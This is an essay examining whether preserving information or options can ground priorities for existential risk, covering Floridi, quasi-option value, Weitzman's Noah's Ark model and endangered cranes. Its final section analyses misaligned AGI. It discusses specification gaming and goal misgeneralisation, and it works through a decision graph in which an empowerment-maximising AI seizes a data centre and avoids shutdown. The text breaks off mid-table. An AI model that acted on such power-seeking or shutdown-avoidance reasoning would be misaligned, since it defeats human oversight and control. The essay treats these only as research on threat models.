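The philosopher Luciano Floridi had already developed a much fuller theory in which destroying information is an evil. Floridi (1999), in *Information ethics*, began with the difficulty that existing moral theories have with computer ethics. Many people think that vandalism is wrong and that a computer crime against a bank has a victim, but Kant's moral principles have trouble explaining why, because they apply only to dealings between human beings. Theories that judge actions by their consequences also have trouble, because the effects of an action on a computer network may be invisible or too complex to add up.

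Floridi's solution is to start with whatever an action affects. He regards everything that exists as an information entity with a minimal moral claim to respect. He considers being, understood as information, more fundamental than life, and entropy more fundamental than pain. He uses "entropy" to mean any destruction or corruption of information entities, which differs from its meaning in physics.

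According to Brey (2008), a critic of the theory, it implies that people have a duty to respect information objects as ends in themselves. They should also avoid causing entropy in the "infosphere", the environment that all these objects make up, prevent and remove such entropy, and help the infosphere to flourish. These duties hold even for an object that nobody will ever use, so Floridi does not need Nero's argument that information might turn out to be useful.

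Another critic, Capurro, in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, questions whether objects in the infosphere have the value that Floridi gives them, and dismisses the infosphere as "nothing but a Platonic phantasy". The dismissal is harsh, but the theory does have a gap, because describing everything as information does not show that everything is valuable. We can also describe every physical object by its mass, but this does not show that mass deserves respect.

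Even if every information entity has a minimal claim, little follows about existential risk. Human extinction would leave the oceans, the mountains and most other species in place, and all of these are information entities too. To explain why extinction would be a catastrophe, Floridi would have to give people, or what people create, a much stronger claim than other things have. He would then have to base that difference on something other than being information.

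### What waiting is worth

The most rigorous argument for keeping options open comes from economics, and it does not treat information as a foundational value. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by the economist Claude Henry showed that postponing an irreversible project can be the better choice even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. The reason is quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the decision-maker is uncertain, cannot undo the project, and can expect to learn more.

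Suppose that a landowner can destroy a habitat now for a gain of 10. If she waits a year, she will learn whether the habitat is worth 30, which has a probability of 0.3, or nothing. She could still destroy it then, but for a gain of only 8. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a general formula for quasi-option value:

QOV = V^l(0) − V^p(0)

- The 0 means that the owner does not carry out the project in the first period.
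- V^l(0) is the expected value of waiting if she learns more before making the final decision.
- V^p(0) is the expected value of waiting if she has to make the final decision without learning anything.

If she learns more, she will keep a valuable habitat and destroy a worthless one:

- V^l(0) = 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 8 = 14.6

If she learns nothing, she can either keep the habitat, with an expected value of 0.3 × 30 = 9, or destroy it for 8. She does better to keep it:

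- V^p(0) = 9

The quasi-option value is therefore 14.6 − 9 = 5.6. An owner who expects to learn will wait, because waiting is worth 14.6 and destroying the habitat now is worth only 10. An owner who ignored the possibility of learning would value waiting at 9 and destroy the habitat at once.

Now suppose that the chance of a valuable habitat is only 0.05. Waiting with learning is worth 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 8 = 9.1, which is less than the 10 from destroying the habitat now. The quasi-option value is still positive, at 1.1, because an owner who waited without learning would destroy the habitat later for 8. But delay reduces the gain from destruction by 2, which is more than learning adds.

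Traeger contrasts quasi-option value with the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for investments. Their measure is the value of the owner's best choice when she can wait and learn, minus the value of her best choice when she must act now or never. It is 14.6 − 10 = 4.6 in the first example and zero in the second, where she gains nothing from being able to wait. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting.

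The owner should wait if the chance *p* of a valuable habitat is above 1/11, or about 9%, because 30*p* + 8(1 − *p*) is then greater than 10. She does not need an exact probability. If experts' estimates range from 15% to 60%, all of them should advise her to wait. If the estimates range from 1% to 20%, the calculation does not determine whether she should wait.

In this example, the information is the news the owner receives about the habitat. Whether the habitat is worth 30 or nothing depends on something else, such as the medicines scientists might find there or the pleasure it gives visitors. The economic argument gives her a reason to keep the habitat until the news arrives, but that reason depends on values other than information.

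### Does preservation dominate destruction?

One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Dominance would be very useful under deep uncertainty, because a person can choose the dominant option without knowing how likely any of the states are. The habitat example does not meet this condition:

| | The habitat proves valuable | The habitat proves worthless |
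|---|---|---|
| **Destroy it now** | 10 | 10 |
| **Wait, then decide** | 30 | 8 |

Waiting is better by 20 if the habitat proves valuable, and worse by 2 if it does not. If the owner could still gain 10 by destroying the habitat later, waiting would weakly dominate. Nero's axiom is therefore correct when preservation is free, harmless and leaves every other option open.

Preservation usually requires giving something else up. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. If a company delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody can have that oil in those five years. Similarly, a foundation that spends money on keeping archives and seed banks cannot spend the same money on preventing a pandemic.

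Nero compares the asymmetry between preserving and destroying to risk aversion, but risk aversion can favour destruction. A landowner who cared only about the worst result would destroy the habitat now for a certain 10, because waiting might leave her with 8. Quasi-option value also does not depend on risk aversion, since the calculations above use plain expected values.

Some things are also dangerous to keep. Vaccination ended the spread of smallpox, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples of the virus. The samples might help researchers develop treatments, but might also escape. Destroying them is better if they would otherwise escape and cause an epidemic, so keeping them cannot dominate. Nero could reply that an epidemic might destroy far more information than the loss of the samples would. That is a sensible reason to destroy them, but it depends on estimates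 of how likely an escape is and how much the research would achieve, which a dominance argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Often both choices are irreversible. Sunstein's earlier paper *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends buying an "option" to prevent irreversible harm later, but warns that sometimes every course of action can cause irreversible harm. The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's bioweapons example prevents extinction but makes authoritarian control permanent. Forming it and refusing to form it could each close off some futures for ever. People following a rule to preserve possibilities would still have to decide which ones to give up.

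Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that when the choice is all or nothing, the prospect of learning more can never make someone commit who would otherwise have waited. This is because more information may help someone who still has a choice but makes no difference to someone who has already committed. The result does not always hold when people can choose how much to do. In one of Epstein's models, a planner who expects to learn more about the value of farms and roads paves over less farmland. In another, a person who expects to learn more may spend either more or less of her wealth now, even though she cannot recover what she spends.

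The irreversibility effect is economists' term for the tendency to keep more flexibility when one expects to learn more. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue that the effect holds more widely than Epstein and others had suggested, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), they report that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

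In climate policy, irreversibility can be a reason to cut emissions early or to wait. Emissions can do permanent damage, but Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, notes that money invested in pollution control is also irrecoverable, which favours waiting until the damage is better understood. Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility And Learning*, adapted an empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, countries should cut emissions less now if they expect to learn more about the damage. This is not a general result, because other models give more weight to the irreversibility of emissions.

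A foundation that works on existential risk faces a similar choice. If it spends its whole endowment on shelters against engineered pandemics, it may later learn that nuclear war is the greater danger and have no money left to address it. But if it keeps the money until it knows more, a pandemic may come before any shelters are built.

### Five meanings of information

Nero defines information as the capacity to generate distinct futures, but not all of the arguments for the axiom concern information in that sense. At least five meanings are relevant:

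| Meaning | What it measures | What has a lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | The average unpredictability of a source of messages | Random noise |
| Algorithmic complexity | The length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string | A random string |
| Physical information | The exact microscopic state of a system | A large volume of hot gas |
| Meaningful knowledge | Content that people can understand and use | A good library |
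| Reachable futures | The number of distinct courses a system could take | The answer depends on which differences count |

Shannon entropy takes its name from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. If the possible messages have probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only about 0.47 bits, because it is easier to predict. Letters typed at random have about 4.7 bits each, while English text has far fewer, since a reader can often guess the next letter. If someone replaced the text of every book in a library with random letters, the entropy would rise but the knowledge would be lost.

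Algorithmic complexity applies to a single string instead of a source. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. So do the first million digits of pi, although they look random. A truly random string has high complexity, because almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. This measure therefore also ranks noise above literature.

Nero's historical examples are about knowledge. Mathematicians preserved theorems that other people could understand, and cryptographers later used them. These cases give a good reason to preserve mathematics, but no reason to preserve a list of random numbers, however high its entropy.

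Economists use "information" in yet another way. In Epstein's paper, one source is more informative than another if everyone who bases a decision on it does at least as well as they would with the other. This definition depends on people already having aims, because otherwise there would be no way to say whether they had done well.

The number of reachable futures is closest to what Nero wants, but those futures are hard to count. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to drink tea or coffee. On an ordinary description, she has two possible futures. If every different position of every molecule in the cup counts as a separate future, she has an enormous number, and so does a puddle. Counting only the differences that matter would avoid this result, but somebody would have to decide which ones matter, and people who disagree about morality will give different answers. Nero's claim that information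 allows them to coordinate would then fail in exactly the cases where they need to coordinate.

Even with an agreed way of counting futures, more would not always be better. If the number of futures is the foundational value, people should choose a world with a thousand possible futures, all miserable in different ways, over one with ten, all happy.

### What the second law of thermodynamics shows

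Nero uses the second law of thermodynamics to argue that destroyed information cannot return, but the law is about heat and work, not directly about whether a language or a species can return. Kelvin's version, one of the two standard statements given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time*, is that no process can have as its sole effect the complete conversion of heat from a source at uniform temperature into work. A ship therefore cannot run on heat from the sea alone.

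Physicists do connect entropy with information. Nero cites Rolf Landauer, who argued that erasing information in a computer must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit at room temperature. But the heat released by erasing a file does not determine whether anyone can recover its contents, which is easy if there is another copy.

Irreversibility is also less simple than Nero's argument suggests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Arrow of Time*, the fundamental laws of physics allow fundamental processes to run in either direction, even though people always experience one-way processes. *Strong Cosmological Principle* uses the conduction of heat to explain how one-way processes can arise. If a metal bar is hot at one end, a physicist can predict from the temperatures along it how the heat will spread. Once the whole bar is equally warm, she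 can no longer tell from its temperature which end was hot. That information is still present in the exact state of the bar's particles, but it has become inaccessible to her.

Similarly, if the only copy of a book burns, nobody can reconstruct the text from the smoke and ash. The knowledge is lost for every practical purpose, although the microscopic physics does not imply that physical information has disappeared. Nero's argument depends on the loss of knowledge being permanent, and ordinary facts about books and fires establish that.

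The second law is also too general to set priorities. Entropy increases when a kettle cools as well as when a library burns. It also increases when somebody copies a manuscript, because the work gives off heat, so if every increase were a serious loss, preserving knowledge would itself do harm. Irreversible changes can also be good. The eradication of smallpox is valuable partly because people hope it will be permanent.

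### Valuable for itself, or as a means?

Suppose humanity dies out but leaves a perfect archive of its science, art and history in orbit, where no person, animal, machine or alien will ever read it. The archive has no value if information is valuable only as a means, because nobody will use it. But if information is valuable in itself, the archive preserves a large part of what mattered about humanity.

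Three of Nero's four reasons depend on information being a means to something else. Uncertainty about future value, the history of useful discoveries and the advantage of being able to choose later all matter only if somebody will eventually benefit. The fourth, irreversibility, shows at most that a loss is permanent. On this reading, information cannot be the foundational value, because its worth comes from what people will use it for. Floridi avoids this difficulty by giving information entities a claim of their own, but he then has to explain why a string of random numbers deserves any respect.

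Wanting to keep a thing available for use is also different from caring about the thing itself. Sunstein finds both in debates about irreversible environmental harm. He thinks option value fits climate change best, since early precautions leave people freer to respond when they learn more. The extinction of a species better fits the idea that some losses are distinctive in kind and nothing else can make up for them, though he does not mean that what is lost is infinitely valuable. Someone who mourns the last tiger may not be thinking about future medicines or any other use, in which case an argument about options would not address what she cares about.

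The best defence of Nero's principle is that information and open options are useful for almost any aim. A religious believer, a utilitarian and a defender of individual rights can all agree to prevent human extinction, because each needs people to survive to achieve what they value. They could support the same spending on asteroid defence without agreeing about why it matters. But this makes survival and open options a shared means to many different values, and those values still provide the justification. The agreement also has limits, because a person who thinks that a future filled with suffering would be worse than extinction has no reason to keep that possibility open.

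## If information is what matters, what should be saved first?

Suppose a funder sets these objections aside and takes preserving information as her basic aim. She cannot preserve everything, so she must decide which losses would be worst. The economist Martin Weitzman developed the fullest method for this, mainly to rank endangered species. *On Diversity* (1992) showed how to measure the diversity of any collection from the differences between each pair of its members. *What to Preserve?* (1993) applied the measure to the world's crane species, and *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998) turned it into a rule for spending a limited budget.

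### Species as libraries

In Weitzman's parable, Noah knows that a flood is coming and that his ark is too small for every species. Taking a species on board represents funding a conservation project, which makes the species more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it. Weitzman treats each species as a library whose books are its genes. Some of these books exist nowhere else, while related libraries hold copies of the others.

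Suppose that two libraries hold 200 books each, and that 100 titles are in both. If they survive with probabilities P₁ and P₂, independently of each other, the expected number of surviving titles is

200P₁ + 200P₂ − 100P₁P₂

The last term avoids counting the shared titles twice when both libraries survive.

*Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem*, a tribute on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, retells one of Weitzman's examples. One species has a 99% chance of survival and another has 1%, and Noah can raise either figure by one percentage point at the same cost. With the library numbers above, helping the safe library adds 1.99 titles, while helping the threatened one adds only 1.01. The shared books will almost certainly survive in the safe library, so protecting the threatened one saves little besides its unique books. Protecting the safe library also makes the shared books safer, because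 the threatened library will almost certainly be lost.

Noah needs a simple rule that he can apply at the door of the ark. Weitzman's rule is to give each species a score and take the highest scores first until the budget runs out:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

- R is the species' priority.
- D is its distinctiveness, or how much it differs from its relatives.
- U is its direct usefulness or appeal, apart from what it adds to diversity.
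- ΔP is the gain in its probability of survival if Noah protects it.
- C is the cost of protecting it.

U is a second value, separate from diversity. Goats are useful and people find pandas charming, regardless of how distinctive either animal is. The sand skink, a small, endangered lizard from Florida, has little of this appeal. Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) notes that large, furry or feathered species seem to attract most of the attention and funding.

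Suppose a million dollars would raise the survival probability of either the skink or the panda by 0.1. If the skink has a D of 20 and a U of 1, it scores 21 × 0.1 = 2.1. If the panda has a D of 8 and a U of 10, it scores 1.8, and the skink goes first. But if the panda's U is 20, the panda scores 2.8 and goes first. Noah therefore has to decide how much charm is worth one unit of distinctiveness, and he can't work that out from genetic data.

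Weitzman did not claim that diversity is all that matters. He observed that people often cite diversity to defend the whooping crane when they really mean it is beautiful or majestic. He left such benefits out of his crane study to keep the example simple, and wrote that others could add them later.

### The fifteen cranes

To apply the method, Weitzman needed to know how much the fifteen species of crane differ. He took the distances from experiments in which a biologist joined a strand of DNA from one species to a strand from another and slowly heated the hybrid. The worse the two strands match, the lower the temperature at which they separate. The distance between two species is the drop in this temperature, in hundredths of a degree Celsius.

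He then defined the diversity of a collection of species, S, by a formula that refers back to itself:

V(S) = the largest value, over every species *i* in S, of V(S without *i*) + d(*i*, S without *i*)

Here d is the distance from species *i* to its nearest relative among the others. To use the formula, one removes a species, records its distance from its nearest remaining relative, and repeats until one species is left. The total is the sum of these distances and a fixed starting value for the last species. If different orders of removal give different totals, one uses the largest.

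For example, suppose species A and B are 30 apart, and both are 100 from C. Losing either A or B alone reduces diversity by 30, but losing both reduces it by 130, because a whole branch of the family tree disappears.

Weitzman also needed the chance that each crane would die out in the wild within 50 years. He consulted several specialists and called the resulting figures "best guesses". The whooping crane of North America had a 35% chance of extinction, and its nearest relative, the Eurasian crane, is at a distance of 29. The black crowned crane of Central Africa had a 19% chance, and its nearest relative, the grey crowned crane, is at a distance of 86. If the nearest relative survives in each case, the expected losses are roughly:

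- Whooping crane: 0.35 × 29 ≈ 10
- Black crowned crane: 0.19 × 86 ≈ 16

The black crowned crane is less endangered, but its expected loss is larger.

Weitzman's full calculation is more complicated, because a crane's relatives may die out too. He used a computer to work through all 2^15 = 32,768 combinations of surviving and extinct species, and discounted future diversity by 2.5% a year. He reported two figures for each crane. Marginal diversity measures how much expected diversity rises when the chance of extinction falls by a small fixed amount, such as one percentage point. Conservation potential measures the gain from making the species completely safe. He scaled each measure so that the fifteen cranes' scores add up to 100.

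| Crane | Chance of extinction in 50 years | Distance to nearest relative | Marginal diversity | Conservation potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian | 35% | 107 | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| White-naped | 21% | 71 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Wattled | 23% | 103 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| Black crowned | 19% | 86 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Whooping | 35% | 29 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Grey crowned | 6% | 86 | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Red-crowned | 29% | 24 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
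| Sandhill | 1% | 114 | 11.1 | 0.8 |

The black crowned crane still ranks above the whooping crane on both measures, but on conservation potential the two are nearly equal. A fairly small error in either extinction probability could reverse their order. The Siberian crane's lead is much more secure, because it is highly endangered and has no close relatives.

The grey crowned crane has the highest marginal diversity of any crane, although it is one of the safer species. Weitzman explains this by imagining that Noah can move one percentage point of survival probability from the black crowned crane to the grey. The chance that both survive falls from 76.14% to 76%, and the chance that both die out falls by the same amount, from 1.14% to 1%. The second change matters more, since losing both would end a lineage that separated from all the other cranes long ago. Noah should therefore protect the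 safer bird, even though this puts the endangered one at greater risk. The case for doing so is stronger for people who discount the future less, because the endangered bird is less likely to survive in the long run.

This advice depends on the cost of protection. If reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point costs the same for either bird, Noah should help the grey crowned crane. But it is probably cheaper to reduce a risk from 19% to 18% than from 6% to 5%. If the cost of a given reduction is inversely proportional to the risk, conservation potential is the right measure, and the black crowned crane comes first. Weitzman thought conservation potential was the more useful guide when costs are unknown, and he had no firm cost data for any of the cranes. A funder comparing catastrophes usually knows even less about costs, and can't rely on anything like the crane experts' broad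 agreement about which species are most endangered. If she cannot estimate the probabilities at all, she could use a version of Noah's problem based on minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available option.

### Why the best plan is extreme

Weitzman proved that Noah's best plan gives some species full protection and others none, with at most one partly protected using whatever money is left. Full protection means as much as money can buy, which may still leave some risk.

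The two libraries show why. Suppose each has a 20% chance of surviving without protection and an 80% chance with full protection, and Noah can afford to fully protect only one. If he does, the expected number of surviving titles is 200 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 184. If he splits the budget and gives each a 50% chance, the expected number is 200 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 175.

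On average, both plans save the same number of unique books. The shared books are more likely to be lost under the even split, because both libraries burn in 25% of cases instead of 16%. The even split also raises the chance that both libraries survive, but a second copy of a shared book doesn't increase the number of titles saved.

Weitzman assumed that each extra point of survival probability costs the same as the last. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, accept this as an approximation over a narrow range, but point out that protecting threatened Australian birds becomes more expensive as their risk of extinction approaches zero. The best plan may then be less extreme, because diminishing returns favour spreading effort.

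The result also doesn't imply that a funder should put all her money into one existential risk. Noah chooses among things to save, and one library can replace another if they hold the same books. But pandemics and nuclear war both threaten the same thing, humanity, and avoiding one is no substitute for avoiding the other.

### When species depend on one another

Weitzman's ranking rule treats the survival of each species as independent of the others. Courtois and colleagues think this suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a forest, where animals eat one another, compete for food and pollinate plants. In their model, each species' survival probability depends partly on those of the others, so a species' score includes how protecting it affects every other species.

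Suppose D + U is 10 for a predator and 9 for its prey, and the same money would directly add ten percentage points to the survival probability of either. If Noah ignores the link between them, protecting the predator is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 and protecting the prey is worth 0.9, so he chooses the predator.

Now suppose that each extra point of survival probability for the prey adds half a point for the predator, while each extra point for the predator takes 0.3 points from the prey. After these effects have fed back on each other, the gains are:

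- Protecting the predator raises its survival probability by 8.7 points and lowers the prey's by 2.6. The total gain is 10 × 0.087 − 9 × 0.026 ≈ 0.64.
- Protecting the prey raises its survival probability by 8.7 points and the predator's by 4.3. The total gain is 9 × 0.087 + 10 × 0.043 ≈ 1.22.

Protecting the prey is now worth almost twice as much. Courtois and colleagues find that rankings can also reverse when species help each other or compete. Noah should protect whichever of a plant and its pollinator does more for the pair, but if two species compete, he should protect the one that does less harm to the other. Like Weitzman's, these scores are an approximation, but Courtois and colleagues prove that following them is better than protecting nothing and set an upper limit on the error.

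They also conclude that the best plan is still extreme when species interact. But their proof seems to show only that the best plan lies on the boundary of what Noah can do, and a plan that spends the whole budget on two half-protected species can lie there too.

Suppose that libraries A and B hold the same 100 books and library C holds 100 different ones. None of the libraries will survive without help. Noah can't protect B directly, but each percentage point of survival probability he gives A adds half a point for B. He can make A certain to survive, make C certain to survive, or give each a 50% chance. Either extreme plan saves 100 titles. Under the split, B has a 25% chance of surviving, so each title in A and B survives with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The expected total is 62.5 + 50 = 112.5 titles. Weitzman's result is therefore safer to apply to independent species than to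 species that depend on one another in an ecosystem.

Interactions matter for cultural information as well. Archives need people to repair and copy them, and a script is little use once nobody can read it. A funder who scored an archive and its readers separately could save the archive but lose the readers, just as Noah could save a predator but let its prey die out.

### A measure that favours threatened species

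Unlike Weitzman, the statistician C. R. Rao measured diversity as the average difference between two members drawn at random from a collection. One way to adapt this measure to extinction is to multiply the difference between each pair of species by the chance that both will survive.

On this measure, the opposite choice is better for the two species with survival probabilities of 99% and 1%. The chance that both survive is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99%. Raising the safe species' survival probability to 100% increases this only to 1%, while raising the threatened species' to 2% doubles it to 1.98%. The even split between the two libraries would also be better, because it raises the chance that both survive from 16% to 25%.

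In a model of three interacting species, economists found that Weitzman's index tends to favour robust species, other things being equal, while Rao's tends to favour threatened ones. Either index could be used to preserve diversity, but they suit different aims. Someone who wants to be sure that at least one member of each old lineage survives has reason to choose Weitzman's, while someone who wants a world in which very different creatures live side by side may prefer Rao's.

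### Genes, books and living cultures

So far all the information has been of one kind, but to compare catastrophes, a funder would also have to weigh genes against books. Writers on conservation have often likened the loss of species to the burning of the ancient library at Alexandria. Sayre's *The Alexandrian Library of Life* quotes one writer's estimate that the genes of twenty randomly chosen creatures contain as many bits as about 400,000 scrolls, roughly the library's entire holdings. By that measure, losing twenty-one kinds of beetle would be worse than losing every book in the library. Many people would reject this, because they don't value one bit of beetle DNA as highly as one bit of Aristotle's writing.

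Sayre, a scholar of literature, objects to the comparison. Nobody can archive or copy a living species as they would a text, and he fears that policymakers may stop protecting habitats if they believe stored genomes are enough. He also points out that the scrolls at Alexandria were manuscripts, and thinks species may resemble manuscripts more than printed books. Handwritten copies of a work differ from one another, as members of a species do, so one specimen does not preserve the whole species.

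According to Sayre, the astrophysicist and novelist Gregory Benford used the same metaphor to support an alternative to Weitzman's ranking. In his version, a reader in the burning library who has no time to pick out Aristotle does better to run through every section and throw texts into a basket at random. Benford proposed freezing samples from a large number of randomly selected species without studying them first. This plan is attractive under deep uncertainty because it needs no estimates of distinctiveness or usefulness. But it assumes that every species is equally worth saving and that a frozen sample preserves enough of what matters.

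The choice of what to count can decide which catastrophe is worse. Suppose that a pandemic kills every human but harms no other species. In a second scenario, humanity survives a nuclear war that destroys many cities and drives many other species to extinction. The table gives the share of each kind of information lost. **The figures are illustrative: they are invented for the comparison and are not forecasts.**

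| What is counted | Pandemic that kills only humans | Nuclear war that humans survive | Worse on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes of species | Almost 0% | 30% | Nuclear war |
| Written records intact after one year | 0% | 40% | Nuclear war |
| Written records intact after 1,000 years | 95% | 45% | Pandemic |
| Living cultures | 100% | 50% | Pandemic |

The pandemic removes one species out of millions, so its score for genome loss is close to zero. For written records, the war's losses are greater at first, but the pandemic's become greater over time. Libraries would be undamaged in the months after the pandemic, but most of their contents would decay without people to maintain them. After the war, survivors could keep copying what was left. The table also needs to specify whether a record counts only while somebody can understand it. If so, the pandemic's losses would be far greater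 from the start.

Adding the measures together does not settle which catastrophe is worse either, because the answer depends on how they are weighted. If genomes, records after one year and living cultures count equally, the average loss is about 33% in the pandemic and 40% in the war. If living cultures count twice as much as each of the others, the average loss is 50% in the pandemic and 42.5% in the war.

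Using Weitzman's genetic distances instead of a count of species would not restore the importance of human extinction. Humans have close living relatives in chimpanzees, whereas the tuatara, a reptile found only in New Zealand, is the last survivor of its order. On genetic distance alone, losing the tuatara would be worse than losing humanity. The funder could avoid this by giving humans a very high U for their happiness, achievements or future. But U stands for the values that information was supposed to replace, and it would then account for almost all of humanity's priority.

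### Can a defender choose a measure?

Simpson (2002), in *Definitions of Biodiversity and Measures of Its Value*, finds that experts on biodiversity have not agreed on what to count. *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation* (1998) describes the core issue in preservation as the "fuzziness of the objective function", meaning that people have not made clear what they are trying to maximise.

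The funder cannot rank anything until she has chosen between genes and cultures, between Weitzman's index and Rao's, and between records that exist and records that somebody can read. The principle that information matters does not settle these choices, because each depends on what she thinks is worth keeping. A single principle was meant to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

The best reply for a defender of information comes from Weitzman's crane paper. He wrote that critics are free to dislike his genetic distances, but in fairness should propose better ones. People who cannot say how different two species are have little hope of measuring the diversity of fifteen, or working out how best to preserve it. The defender could add that every aim needs a measure, and that people also disagree about how to measure wellbeing. An explicit measure at least lets others see the judgement and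 test how much depends on it.

Sometimes the choice of measure makes little difference. The Siberian crane is near the top on both of Weitzman's figures, so Noah can protect it without choosing between them. A catastrophe that killed all humans and most other species would be worse than the nuclear war by almost any measure, so a funder could prioritise preventing it without settling on one.

This is a good defence of measuring information, but a weaker defence of basing all priorities on it. In the choice between the pandemic and the nuclear war, a biologist who counted genomes and a linguist who counted living languages would support different projects, and each could claim to follow the principle.

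## What does a principle of preserving information or options imply about misaligned AGI?

Suppose a misaligned AGI copies every book and recording, sequences the genome of every species and scans every human brain in full detail. It stores the archive in thousands of places, so that no accident can destroy all the copies. Then it takes the world's land and energy for its own projects, and humanity dies out. This is plainly an existential catastrophe, and a funder who bases all her priorities on preserving information should be able to explain why.

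### What the archive keeps

Whether the world has lost any information depends on which of the five meanings she has in mind:

| Meaning of information | What happens to it | Is there a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | People stop producing messages, but the AGI can produce messages that are just as unpredictable. | No |
| Algorithmic complexity | The archive holds every string that people had recorded, and more. | No |
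| Physical information | The exact state of the world changes, but microscopic physics does not imply that any information disappears. | No |
| Meaningful knowledge | The AGI can understand and use everything in the archive. | Only if people must be the ones who understand it |
| Reachable futures | Humanity can no longer bring about any future, but the AGI may be able to bring about more futures than humanity could. | Only if it matters who can reach them |

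Nero could answer that an archive, unlike a living society, produces no new ideas. But the AGI that owns this archive could grow people from the stored genomes or run the brain scans as simulations, so futures with humans in them remain possible even if the AGI never chooses one.

Nero also proposes deciding whether to preserve, control or eliminate something by its marginal effect on the space of future trajectories. People use a great deal of land and energy. If the AGI could open up more distinct futures with those resources, this rule would favour replacing people.

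Nero has a better reply, which appeals to uncertainty. The scans might miss something important, or the AGI might overestimate its ability to rebuild a society from them, so a cautious system would keep the originals alive. This is a reason to keep some people, but not to leave them in charge. A few thousand in a well-run reserve might be enough, like rare animals in a zoo. Those people would have no influence over the long-term future, which is the permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

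To condemn both outcomes, the funder has to add to the principle. She could add a second basic value, that people's lives matter in themselves. Or she could count a future as open only if people can choose it, which stays closer to Nero's idea but is no longer neutral about who holds the options.

### Would an objective measure make alignment easier?

Nero nevertheless wants AGI to put the framework into practice, because people are poor at coordinating globally. Nero also claims that the framework would turn alignment into a "tractable engineering constraint" by replacing vague values with objective mathematical metrics.

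An objective measure is useful only if it measures the right thing. The archiving AGI could score well on most measures of information, so engineers could meet their target and still build a system that ends humanity.

AI systems also exploit gaps between a measure and what its designers wanted, even when the measure is objective. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on how high the top of the red block was, so it turned the red block on its end instead.

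Even a flawless measure would solve only part of the problem, because a system may not adopt the goal that its designers measured. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that learned to open chests with keys, but also came to pursue keys as a goal. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Designers may not notice such a goal in advance, since advanced systems are hard to interpret and may have reasons to hide their goals.

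A measure of information could still help with narrow tasks. For example, engineers could test whether a system ever deletes the only copy of a file, which is much easier than testing whether it keeps the right futures open for humanity.

### Why more options usually mean more resources

Researchers have studied formal agents that keep their options open for more than twenty years. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its future states. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent's actions make no difference to what happens next, its empowerment is zero. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) compares two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. The agent with the key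 has more empowerment, even if it never leaves.

A related idea from physics, causal entropic forces, describes systems that move towards positions that keep the greatest variety of paths open over a set period.

A small decision graph shows where such aims can lead. A state is reachable if some sequence of available actions leads to it. Suppose an AI system has three choices, each of which leads to one or more end states where it will stay for good:

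- It can allow its operators to shut it down, which leads to one end state.
- It can carry on with the computers it has, which lets it reach three other end states.
- It can first take over a data centre, which lets it reach those three and six more.

If the system always gets the result it chooses, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states it can reach. An agent that maximises empowerment will take the data centre whatever the nine end states contain, even at some risk. If there is a chance *p* that the operators catch it and shut it down, its expected number of available end states is 9 − 8*p*. This is more than three when *p* is below 75%, so an agent that maximised the expected number of end states would accept a 70% chance of getting caught.

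Alexander Turner and colleagues asked in 2021 whether agents with other goals would also seek options. As Thorstad reports, they define the power of a state as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

- *s* is the agent's current state, and R(*s*) is the reward it gets there.
- γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher if the agent cares more about later rewards.
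- V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts in *s*.
- E is the average over the different sets of rewards the agent might have.

The formula subtracts R(*s*) because power should reflect only what the agent can still influence. The factor at the front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose the reward for each end state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In this graph, power is then simply the expected reward of the best end state the agent can reach. With *n* end states, that is *n*/(*n* + 1):

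| Choice | Reachable end states | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
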